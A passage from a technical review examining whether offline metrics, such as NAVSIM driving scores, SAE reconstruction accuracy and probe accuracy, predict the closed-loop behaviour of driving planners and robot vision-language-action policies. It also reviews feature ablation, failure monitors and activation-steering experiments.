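| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
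| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |

The collision term can do little to distinguish these eight planners, since they all score between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. Wang and colleagues found that a much simpler score, the on-road term multiplied by progress, matches the full formula's correlation for these planners even though it leaves out collisions.

### The case of SafeDrive

SafeDrive scores best of the eight on all three safety terms. It ranks third on NAVSIM's overall score but fifth in closed loop, where it completed 42% of routes without an infraction, compared with 50% for both VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt.

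Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution. They say SafeDrive's detailed safety checks keep it away from other vehicles, which NAVSIM rewards. In a simulator with reactive traffic, the same caution would make it wait for gaps, miss green lights and run out of time. The caution would barely lower its NAVSIM score, because a slightly slow car loses little progress in four seconds, whereas the delay can build up over a whole route.

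The published figures give this explanation only limited support. SafeDrive's progress score is the third highest of the eight, above VADv2's and Hydra-NeXt's. Bench2Drive has two scoring protocols, and the one used for these eight Driving Scores relaxes the time limit and reports slow driving as a separate efficiency figure, so the penalty for driving too slowly cannot have lowered SafeDrive's score directly. Caution could still have lowered the score in other ways, for instance by leaving the car blocked in traffic, but nobody has tested this by examining which routes SafeDrive failed and why.

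Whatever the cause, reweighting the formula would not correct the order. SafeDrive beats VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt on all four terms in the table, and comfort is at least 99.9 for all eight planners. Any score that rises with each term will therefore rank SafeDrive above those two, even though both drove better. The offline test lacks some information that matters in closed-loop driving.

### What eight planners can show

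A sample of eight is small for comparing correlations. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.5 to 0.98 for the full score, 0.3 to 0.97 for progress, and −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision term. These intervals overlap too much to show that progress predicts driving better than collision avoidance does. Leaving out just SafeDrive raises the collision term's correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67.

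The closed-loop scores are also noisy. Wang and colleagues note that an unchanged planner's Driving Score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and most of the published figures come from a single run. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt differ by only about 2 points, as do WoTE and Hydra-MDP, so the true order within each pair is uncertain. The planners also differ in their cameras, vision networks and training data, any of which could affect both scores.

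The planners in this sample have Driving Scores from 46 to 89. A rule-based offline score can put planners that widely spread in roughly the right order, but displacement error can't do so reliably.

In a larger comparison with a different kind of offline test, *DriveHierarchy* (2026) asked 15 vision-language models (models that take images and text) about recorded traffic scenes and then had them drive in 100 simulated scenarios. Closed-loop driving scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with scores on questions about what is in a scene, 0.60 on questions that require combining several views or moments, and 0.42 on questions about what will happen next. These correlations mostly compare models that could hardly drive. The best averaged 12.6 points, and seven of the 15 averaged less than one. The correlations might be quite different for models that drive competently.

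### Different versions of one model

An interpretability fix produces a second version of the same planner, so the most relevant studies are those that altered one model and scored it on both recorded and actual driving.

The most encouraging result is from the driverless taxi company Waymo. Its 2025 technical report *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that offline loss and closed-loop failures both follow power laws as training data and compute grow within one family of models. Failures follow the curve aCᵇ + K, where C is compute and a, b and K are fitted constants. When b is negative, failures fall towards K as compute increases. Within such a family, lower offline loss goes with fewer closed-loop failures, but according to Wang and colleagues, this relationship does not hold across different architectures.

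Scaling up a model tends to improve many of its abilities together, which may be why scores on recorded driving and actual driving agree. A fix changes only one thing, and narrower changes have given less consistent results, even within a single model.

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, to follow routes in AlpaSim, a simulator built from recordings of real streets. One variant, trained for longer on human driving logs, had the lowest displacement error in its family but added the most at-fault failures (runs in which the car caused a collision or left the road). This variant and three others that relied more on the human logs each added 3 to 18 such failures. The evidence is thin because the researchers trained most of these variants only once and the change in the overall score was too small to distinguish from noise. Their explanation,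 which agrees with the theory of state distributions, is that once the car is somewhere the human driver never was, the log gives the right action for a different place and time.

The two kinds of score also ranked the final openpilot model and another planner, DrivoR, in opposite order. DrivoR had the highest NAVSIM score in the comparison, 93.7, but scored 0.35 out of 1 on AlpaSim. The openpilot model scored 88.5 on NAVSIM and 0.91 on AlpaSim. The AlpaSim gap is partly due to familiarity, because the openpilot model had trained in that simulator and DrivoR had not.

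In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained driving models to cope with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. They first trained the models offline on an expert's demonstrations, then in closed loop with a form of DAgger. To score the models offline, they queried them at fixed moments along the expert's drive and measured the share of plans that avoided the pedestrian. In closed loop, they counted collisions with the pedestrian and safe passages, in which the car got past without an incident.

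| Model and training | Offline: collision-free plans | Closed loop: pedestrian collisions | Closed loop: safe passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, original | 39.0% | 43.6% | 15.3% |
| ReCogDrive, offline training | 76.5% | 9.8% | 42.9% |
| ReCogDrive, closed-loop training | 53.4% | 4.9% | 85.9% |
| AutoVLA, original | 26.1% | 35.6% | 59.5% |
| AutoVLA, offline training | 57.9% | 74.9% | 22.7% |

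Offline training improved ReCogDrive's scores both on recorded driving and when the model drove. The same procedure more than doubled AutoVLA's share of collision-free plans on recorded driving, but it also more than doubled the rate at which the model hit the pedestrian when it drove. Both models would have appeared much safer from the offline scores alone.

The offline score erred in the opposite direction for the version of ReCogDrive trained in closed loop. That version scored 53.4% offline, against 76.5% for the one trained on demonstrations, yet in simulation it had half as many collisions and twice as many safe passages. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because their simulator carries out only the first half-second of each plan before getting a new one. Training there would improve the start of the plan and neglect the rest, whereas the offline score covers all of it. A small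 trial on a real van favoured the version trained on demonstrations, so the simulation results aren't conclusive either.

The original version of LAW, a third planner, avoided the pedestrian in 96.7% of its offline plans, but only because it barely moved. The researchers detected this with control scenes that contained the parked vehicle but no pedestrian, where LAW braked unnecessarily every time.

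### When a few centimetres matter

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to a small interpretability fix. The method smooths the middle of every path each planner produces, without changing the path's endpoint or the planner's network. No finding about the network's internals motivated the smoothing, but it allows the same comparison of a planner with and without a small change.

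In 34 scenes, each original path was compared with its smoothed version in the same situation. Smoothing lowered the displacement error of one planner, VaVAM, by 3 centimetres and raised UniAD's by the same amount. The closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 for VaVAM and from 27.8 to 37.3 for UniAD. Displacement error therefore barely reflected VaVAM's large improvement, and it got slightly worse for UniAD even though that planner's driving improved. In the same scenes, VaVAM's plans were closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in runs it completed (2.0 metres).

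Part of the gain reflects comfort rather than safety, because the closed-loop score includes comfort, which smoothing improves directly. VaVAM's score also more than doubled in a second simulator that does not measure comfort, so smoothing improves more than comfort. But on the full set of 185 test scenes, VaVAM's collision-avoidance score rose only from 52 to 54. For a planner called LTF, the overall score rose from 17.9 to 20.7 while the collision-avoidance score fell from 44 to 38. A developer who wants fewer collisions has to measure them separately, in closed loop as well as offline.

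Zhang and colleagues did find a useful offline measure, the number of points on each planned path that would require the car to turn, brake or accelerate beyond set physical limits. Across ten planner variants, those that broke the limits more often tended to gain more from smoothing, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (p = 0.048). This measure counts the specific fault that smoothing repairs, which is probably why it was more informative than distance from the human path.

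*DriveHierarchy* also targeted a model's weaknesses, training it only on the question types where it lagged furthest behind the best model. The trained model's closed-loop score rose from 0.9 to 8.0, so the offline diagnosis led to better driving. The size of the offline gain was less informative about driving. Training on perception questions alone raised the overall offline score by 2.1 points and gave a closed-loop score of 4.9. The corresponding figures were 0.4 and 5.2 for memory questions, and 7.1 and 4.6 for prediction questions. Larger offline gains went with lower closed-loop scores, although the closed-loop differences are small and might be noise.

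### From ranking planners to judging a fix

Offline scores can rank whole planners fairly well but still misorder the small safety differences that a fix is meant to produce. On NAVSIM, VADv2's collision term is 1.7 points below perfect. If a fix removed a third of that shortfall and changed nothing else, VADv2's overall score would rise from 89.3 to about 89.8. SafeDrive outscored VADv2 by 2.3 points, more than four times that gain, yet drove worse, so a half-point gain is weak evidence that the fixed planner is safer on the road. A single closed-loop run would not settle the question either, because an unchanged planner's Driving Score can vary by 5 points between runs.

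Developers can reasonably use offline scores to reject fixes that clearly make driving worse, such as one that makes the planner steer off the road in ordinary scenes. But a lower offline safety score doesn't always mean that a fix makes driving worse. A developer who screened versions of ReCogDrive by how often their plans were collision-free would have discarded the version that hit the fewest pedestrians in simulation.

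## Do accurate probes and sparse features predict what a robot does?

The offline driving scores are at least based on a planner's output. Researchers who study a robot policy's internals often score how accurately a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activations, which is further from behaviour. These scores have been poor predictors of what robots do. An SAE can reproduce activations almost perfectly and still leave a robot unable to finish a single task, and a probe can detect an instruction that the robot does not follow. Findings about which features drive a movement or precede a failure have held up better, though not on every policy.

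Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks each. In the Object suite, the robot picks up a named grocery item and puts it in a basket. In the Goal suite, the same scene allows several tasks, so the robot must rely on the instruction to select one.

### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenVLA and π0.5, then ran each policy with the SAE's reconstruction in place of one layer's real activations. Their main offline score was the share of variance explained (R²), which is 1 minus the ratio of squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations.

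| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success, real activations | Success, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 (last) | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

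π0.5 kept a success rate above 95% at all eight layers tested. The SAE at OpenVLA's layer 16 was more accurate than any of those for π0.5, yet with it the robot failed every task.

Variance explained can mislead because it weights each direction in the activations by how much it varies. Suppose a layer had only two independent directions, one with a variance of 999 and one with a variance of 1 that determines when the gripper closes. An SAE that captured only the first would explain 99.9% of the variance but lose the gripper signal. OpenVLA's SAEs did lose some relevant information. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell successful rollouts from failed ones. On the Spatial suite, its balanced accuracy was 98% from the raw activations but 79% from the SAE features (guessing would score 50%). On the Object suite, it fell only from 94% to 93%.

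Jin and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way OpenVLA outputs actions. Each action consists of seven tokens, and each token selects one of 256 bins, or ranges of values, for one component of the motion. The network picks the highest-scoring bin, so a small error in the activations can change which bin it picks. A rollout of 200 steps includes 1,400 such choices. The failed rollouts typically ended in a stall. The policy commanded almost no motion, so the camera image stayed the same, and the policy again commanded almost no motion. Tests on recorded data cannot reveal this loop, because the next recorded image comes from a robot that did move. π0.5 outputs continuous motion, which Jin and colleagues consider more tolerant of small errors.

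*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It also found that SAEs reduced OpenVLA to 0% success at every layer except the last, then tested OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same backbone but outputs continuous motion. With an SAE inserted, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate averaged 80% over all 32 layers, against 95% without one. This supports the explanation, although OpenVLA-OFT also predicts eight steps at a time, which gives errors fewer chances to feed back through the camera.

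Jin and colleagues studied single features by keeping the real activations and changing only the chosen feature's contribution to them. An engineer can therefore test one feature of OpenVLA even though replacing its activations with the full reconstruction would stop the robot.

### Averaging over action tokens

π0.5's action expert works on 50 tokens at once, one for each upcoming step of motion. Some researchers average the tokens of a moment into a single vector before fitting an SAE. When Grant and colleagues ran π0.5's action expert on reconstructions of that average, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though R² was above 0.95. They argue that the tokens distinguish approaching an object from handling it and finishing the task, and that averaging erases the distinction. R² did not register the loss because the SAE had only to reproduce the average, which no longer contained that information.

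The test was repeated on four other policies. The reconstruction error below is the average squared error divided by the variance, for SAEs that treat each token separately.

| Policy | Reconstruction error, separate tokens | Success, no SAE | Success, separate tokens | Success, averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.018 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.072 | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
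| X-VLA | 0.008 | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 0.002 | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.010 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Reconstruction error does not predict how much success a policy loses, even when the SAE is fitted to separate tokens. X-VLA's error was a ninth of OpenVLA-OFT's, but X-VLA lost 45 points of success and OpenVLA-OFT only 15. No single way of fitting an SAE suits every policy. SmolVLA did equally well with separate and averaged tokens, while X-VLA did much better with averaged tokens. Grant and colleagues' result for π0.5 is lower than the 95% or more that Jin and colleagues found, but the two groups trained different SAEs, and Grant and colleagues averaged over all 18 layers of the action expert.

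Further tests make it unlikely that the collapse on π0.5 was specific to one SAE. Grant and colleagues varied the number of active features from 32 to 128, at two layers and on all four suites. Separate tokens gave a higher success rate than averaged tokens in all 16 combinations. In total, 314 of 480 rollouts succeeded with separate tokens and 13 of 480 with averaged tokens.

Much of the damage from averaging depends on how the result is put back into the network. Like Jin and colleagues, Grant and colleagues tried adding the SAE's edit to the original activations instead of replacing them. With averaged tokens, this raised success from 0% to 73% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% on GR00T N1.5 and from 3% to 100% on X-VLA. Each comparison covers a single setting, and the starting figures for X-VLA and GR00T are far below the averages in the table, so these settings may be unusual. There is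 no such comparison for π0.5. The recovery is not evidence that the SAE captured what the policy needs, because adding the edit keeps the original activations, including everything the SAE missed.

### What single features do in a rollout

To find features that matter for behaviour, Jin and colleagues located recurring events in the robot's motion, such as reaching an object or releasing it. They ranked features by how sharply their strength changed at those events. They then zeroed the top features one at a time throughout whole rollouts and compared the results with those from zeroing randomly chosen features that were active at least occasionally.

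| Where the feature was zeroed | Success, no edit | Event features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, four layers | About 97% | 94% to 96% | 95.8% to 96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | 0% to 15% | 73% to 96% |

On OpenVLA, the offline ranking identified features that affected success. The event features lowered success by 19 points, while features ranked by average strength, regardless of timing, lowered it by less than 5. The ranking was of little use on π0.5. Hardly any single feature in the vision-language part made a difference, and nearly every highly ranked feature in the action expert stopped the robot, whether ranked by timing or strength.

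A random feature may be only weakly active, so zeroing it may change the activations less than zeroing a strong one. Jin and colleagues therefore ran another comparison on 20 tasks, scaling a selected feature to 60% of its strength and making changes of the same size in other directions. For π0.5's action expert, success fell from 99% to 77% with the SAE feature, 79.5% with a direction from principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variance) and 89% with a random direction. Much of the harm thus came from the size of the change, and the SAE feature was barely more disruptive than the principal component, which can be found without an SAE. On OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a detectable effect.

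The event used to identify a feature is also a poor guide to which tasks depend on it. Jin and colleagues selected features from events in one task and suppressed them in another. On OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other, and π0.5 showed the same pattern. They suggest that the features are involved in reaching, grasping and other movements that many tasks share. Grant and colleagues similarly found that a feature can identify a task without affecting it. In π0.5, single features could identify the tasks involving a given concept, such as opening something, with 100% accuracy. When they ablated a feature chosen for its link to a concept, success on the Object suite stayed at 93%. Ablating a feature chosen because it tracked the robot's motion lowered success by 14 points.

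The strength of an edit matters as much as the choice of feature. Jin and colleagues scaled features in π0.5's action expert to different levels between zero and normal strength, and the success rate rose from near zero to its usual level within a narrow part of that range. A small error in setting the strength can therefore turn a harmless edit into one that destabilises the arm.

The effect of an edit also depends on how long it lasts. In a further test on π0.5, Jin and colleagues used only starting positions from which the unedited policy had succeeded. When they zeroed one feature for about the last 10 steps before the expected completion, success was 84%. When they zeroed it for the last 30 steps, success was 71%, compared with 92% when they zeroed a random feature for the same period. Success was 58% with a 30-step window earlier in the task, and 17% when the edit lasted the whole rollout.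 An offline test applies the edit at one recorded moment, so it corresponds to the shortest of these edits.

Success rates can also hide an effect. On OpenVLA's Spatial suite, when both the original and the edited rollout succeeded, zeroing an event feature still moved the arm's path by an average of 4.5 centimetres, compared with 1.8 for a random feature. A deviation of that size could matter for a fix to the wiping arm, even if the table still ended up clean.

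Jin and colleagues also tried feature scaling on a physical Mobile ALOHA arm running π0.5. They instructed the robot to approach either red or yellow poker-style chips and swapped the chips' positions between trials. Suppressing features in the last layer of the action expert left the arm farther from the requested colour, while suppressing them in earlier layers gave noisier results. The researchers limited the strength of the edits because stronger ones could cause large, dangerous movements. The experiment showed that the features influence how well the robot follows its instruction, but it did not show that an engineer can use them to choose the colour.

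Häon and colleagues had proposed finding meaningful directions in a VLA by checking which words each direction is associated with. Jin and colleagues tested this on the same arm. They picked six directions linked to words for red and six linked to words for yellow, and added each set during 10 rollouts. The effects overlapped with those of random directions, while naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect.

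### Information that a policy encodes but does not act on

Grant and colleagues trained linear probes to tell apart several kinds of prompt, such as a correct instruction, an empty one and a negated one. The probes were over 99% accurate on every policy that takes instructions. Yet π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 trials when told not to, compared with 26 of 30 when given the ordinary instruction. Robot demonstrations seldom show anyone obeying a negated command, so this is an odd test. But on two LIBERO suites, naming a different object in the instruction also made no significant difference to where the arm ended up.

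π0.5 does not ignore language altogether. With an empty prompt, its success rate fell from 91% to 32% on the Object suite and from 93% to 6% on the Goal suite, where the scene does not reveal the task. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy uses the instruction mainly when the scene leaves the task unclear.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, devised a fairer test than negation. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. Besides two VLAs, they tested FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which are also trained to predict future video. They recorded which object the robot made a committed attempt to approach or handle.

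| Policy | Setting | Tried the named object | Tried the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 nevertheless identified the newly named object with nearly perfect accuracy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the policies encode which object was named, but that this information rarely determines which object the robot picks. The policies relied on the scene instead. In many robot datasets each scene always comes with the same task, so a policy can learn which object to take from the scene alone.

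The probe result is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests, because the probes read activations at the positions of the instruction's words. Those words include the object's name, so a probe could decode it even if the information never reached the part of the network that produces motion. But Jiang and colleagues also decoded an action from intermediate layers and found that, for the same camera image, changing the instruction changed that action. The new instruction therefore had some effect on the predicted action, but not enough to redirect the robot.

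Jiang and colleagues report several signs that accompany the failure, without claiming that any of them causes it. Instruction tokens supplied 26% to 28% of the input to π0.5's action expert on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot, as measured by attention. In one example, the token for the newly named sauce still attended to the original one. Fine-tuning also made the activations vary more with the scene and less with the named object.

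Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied the same question entirely offline, on 10,000 moments from LIBERO demonstrations. They ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with altered instructions and recorded the activations. They then used activation patching, which here meant restoring the activations from the original instruction at one layer, and measured how much closer the output came to the demonstrated action.

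Both policies reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "left" in place of "right". Naming an object that was not in the scene had much less effect. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every output with the original demonstration, so their results show that language influences the action but not that the policy interprets it correctly. They say that closed-loop rollouts would help settle whether it does. In Jiang and colleagues' rollouts, the robots' predicted actions also responded to language, but the arms reached for the wrong object.

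Wulff and Cangelosi also compared activation patching with attribution patching, which takes less compute because it estimates the same effects from gradients. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.95 on GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 on π0.5. For reversed directions, the attribution patching estimate for π0.5 had the wrong sign. An engineer who used attribution patching to choose which layer of π0.5 to edit could therefore pick the wrong one, whether or not offline results carry over to rollouts.

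### Injecting one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues tested which activations govern motion. They recorded activations from the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during one task. Then they gave the robot a different scene and instruction, and replaced those layers' activations with the recorded ones at every step. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot's movements matched the recorded task better than the one it had been told to do.

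A random direction of the same magnitude did not have this effect. The movements resembled the recorded task in 50% of 50 episodes, and in 45.5% of 200 episodes in a repeat, about what chance would give. But the random direction also cut success on the instructed task from 95% to 30% on the Goal suite and from 92% to 0% on the Object suite in the repeat. Someone who counted only failures of the instructed task could have mistaken general disruption for control.

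They obtained similar results on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with two tasks: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks.

| Condition | Did block stacking when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction, same magnitude | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight remaining toy trials, the arm first reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The researchers then moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or whatever object was there. They interpret this as evidence that the policy stores tasks as movements tied to fixed coordinates.

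That interpretation goes further than the experiment supports. The injection overwrites the last two layers before the output. Grant and colleagues note that if π0.5 also starts from the same random noise, as they ensured on the UR10e, the injection reproduces the recorded action exactly. The arm was in effect replaying a recording, so it would reach for the object's old position whatever its cameras showed. Without the injection, the policy did reach for the moved object. A benchmark they cite gives better evidence for their view. Shifting objects in LIBERO scenes reduces π0.5's success rate from over 90% to between 8% and 38%.

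The results on other policies depend on the measure. GR00T N1.5 followed the recorded task in 57% of episodes when judged by the direction of its commands, excluding near ties, and in 7% when judged by gripper velocity. SmolVLA followed it in 52%.

We learn more about how π0.5 uses language from a narrower edit. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added a single direction to the activations at an early layer of the vision-language part. They computed this direction from the difference between the activations for the real instruction and those for the filler. Out of 150 episodes in each condition, the robot completed the intended task in 113 with the added direction, 12 with filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 139 with the real instruction. When the direction was added, the policy still had to respond to its cameras and produce the movements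 itself.

Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 but not on OpenVLA-OFT. In each case the researchers used the edit to supply a goal missing from the prompt. They did not test whether the edit could override a competing instruction or make a robot take the named object when the scene suggests another.

### Where offline findings held up

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether features cause the motions they are named for. They named features of OpenVLA from recorded rollouts, using concepts such as "the arm moves down next", and clamped each feature to a high value while the robot ran in simulation. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the arm moved in the named direction, and the share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random features and random directions barely moved the arm.

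On π0.5, clamping moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Clamping a feature named for motion towards +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, whereas with random features the share was 48%. The name was an accurate description, since the feature activated before movements towards +x. Ahmed and colleagues traced the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. The gradient of the action pointed against every direction that predicted the same movement, including those found by probes. An engineer could have discovered this offline by checking how the feature affects the next action, but not by checking its name against more recordings.

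Monitors avoid much of the difficulty because they don't change the policy's actions, so the robot visits the same states as before until someone acts on an alarm. Researchers often score monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5. In simulation, the monitor that Ahmed and colleagues built from named features reached 0.99 on π0.5, the same as one built from all the activations. It caught 99% of failures, typically 10 steps after they began, with false alarms in 3% of successful rollouts. On a real arm, AUROC was 0.70 for a stove task and 0.60 for stacking cups, and neither result was clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to short recordings, because an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds.

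A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful warning. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, examined 500 OpenVLA rollouts on LIBERO's longer tasks, about half of them successful. They estimated when each failure became unavoidable by restarting the policy from saved simulator states. SAE features predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.81 over all moments in the test rollouts, but 0.71 before failure became unavoidable.

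| Alarm threshold | Successful rollouts with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Even a timely alarm is useful only if a person or another controller can then rescue the task, which these experiments did not test. A feature that predicts failure also does not necessarily reveal its cause. Of the 30 rollouts in which one OpenVLA feature was most active, 29 were failures, but Rogers and colleagues found that the feature became active while the robot was almost still near an object. It may simply reflect a stall that has already begun.

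They suggest exploring such features as rewards in future training, but have not yet tested this. A policy trained to raise such a score could reach states where the score no longer correlates with success.

### Which offline measures failed, and on which policies

| Offline measure | Where it failed to predict behaviour | Where it agreed with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by an SAE | OpenVLA; X-VLA with separate tokens; π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT with averaged tokens | π0.5 and SmolVLA with separate tokens |
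| Accuracy of probes for the instruction | π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 | No clear case |
| Names of motion features | π0.5, where the direction was reversed | OpenVLA, for 12 of 14 concepts |
| Ranking of features by events | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
| Prediction of failure from features | π0.5 on a real arm, where results were inconclusive | OpenVLA and π0.5 in simulation |

No policy was consistently easier to assess offline. OpenVLA stopped working when an SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations, but its individual features mostly moved the arm as their names suggested. π0.5 tolerated the replacement well, but its motion features had the opposite effect to the one their names suggested. An engineer who wants to suppress the wiping arm's pressing feature would therefore need to run two separate checks on her own policy. She would run the arm with the SAE's reconstruction in place, then see which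 way suppressing the feature changes the next push. Passing both checks would justify testing the edit on whole wipes, but it would not show how the edit affects the table.

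## Can steering change a robot's behaviour without breaking its task?

Steering can change how a robot moves, how it grasps and which object it picks up while it still completes its task. The clearest successes come from edits whose strength depends on what the robot is doing at that moment. Strong steering that stays constant has often made the robot fail its task, and one gentler method kept success rates high in its main experiment by barely changing the robot's behaviour.

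### Choosing neurons by their words

Häon and colleagues looked for neurons to steer without collecting any new robot data. Their method uses the matrix that a VLA inherits from its language model, which turns activations into scores for words. The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons:

FFN(x) = Σ mᵢ(x)vᵢ

Here mᵢ(x) is neuron i's activation on the current input, and vᵢ is the fixed vector it contributes. Multiplying vᵢ by the output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For one neuron in π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs actions as tokens, the top-scoring tokens included "slow", "slowest" and "calm". The researchers grouped neurons with related words into a cluster and set mᵢ(x) to the same constant for every neuron in it.

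The experiment used OpenVLA on LIBERO's ten long tasks, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. The gripper moved 28% farther on average with clusters for "fast" than with clusters for "slow", and 149% farther in the most favourable setting. In at least one setting, it moved slightly less far with "fast" than with "slow". Clusters for "up" worked mainly when their neurons came from the later half of the network.

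The physical tests used π0-FAST, fine-tuned on a UR5 arm. For one task, a person had demonstrated carrying a toy penguin to a basket at three different heights, with instructions that never mentioned height. Clamping neurons for "low" produced the lowest paths over ten rollouts, but clamping neurons for "high" left the paths at about the same height. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions while the computer recorded what each steered version would have commanded. The "slow" edit shortened those commands, but this is an offline result.

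Häon and colleagues did not report success rates, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether steering made the robot fail more often. They warn that a cluster may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". The words used to choose a steering direction also may not reliably predict its effect. Jin and colleagues found that directions chosen by such words had little more effect than random ones on another robot arm.

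### A feedback controller that barely steered

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* extends the method with CTRL-STEER, which adjusts the strength of the edit as the robot moves. The researchers picked ten neurons in OpenVLA with words for motion and set a target for the gripper's height or speed. At step t, the error eₜ is the target minus the current value, and the controller sets the strength to

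αₜ = K_P·eₜ + K_I·(e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ) + K_D·(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

This is a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering, named after its three terms:

- The proportional term, K_P·eₜ, responds to the present error. If the gripper is twice as far below its target height, this term is twice as large.
- The integral term adds up all the errors so far. The policy's training keeps pulling the arm back to its usual path, and this term makes the edit stronger for as long as the arm stays below the target.
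- The derivative term responds to the change in the error. When the gap is closing quickly, the term is negative and weakens the edit, so the arm is less likely to overshoot.

The three constants were 4, 0.5 and 1, and the researchers kept αₜ between 0 and 20. They also trained a second controller by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). It started from the PID controller's settings, set a separate strength for each neuron, and was rewarded for both the steered quantity and task completion. Each task needed its own learned controller.

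The table averages the results over the four LIBERO suites, with 20 rollouts per task.

| Steering | Mean height, steering for height | Success, steering for height | Mean speed, steering for speed | Success, steering for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
| Fixed, strength 5 | 0.79 m | 70.8% | 14.4 cm/s | 71.6% |
| Fixed, strength 10 | 0.79 m | 71.3% | 14.1 cm/s | 57.9% |
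| Fixed, strength 20 | 0.76 m | 27.4% | 12.3 cm/s | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 0.79 m | 71.0% | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 0.79 m | 73.9% | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

Fixed steering at strength 20 badly hurt task performance and didn't raise the robot's average height or speed. The two controllers kept task success between 71% and 76%, but the robot averaged about 14 cm/s with or without them, well below the 30 cm/s target.

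Mean speed includes the pauses for grasping, so the researchers also measured how far the speed exceeded 20 cm/s during fast movements. This excess was about 3 cm/s for the unsteered policy and both controllers, compared with 4.2 cm/s for fixed steering at strength 20. So the controllers preserved task success partly because they steered very little. Fixed steering at strength 5 preserved success equally well, also without changing the behaviour. The learned controller succeeded more often, but it had been trained with a reward for completing those tasks.

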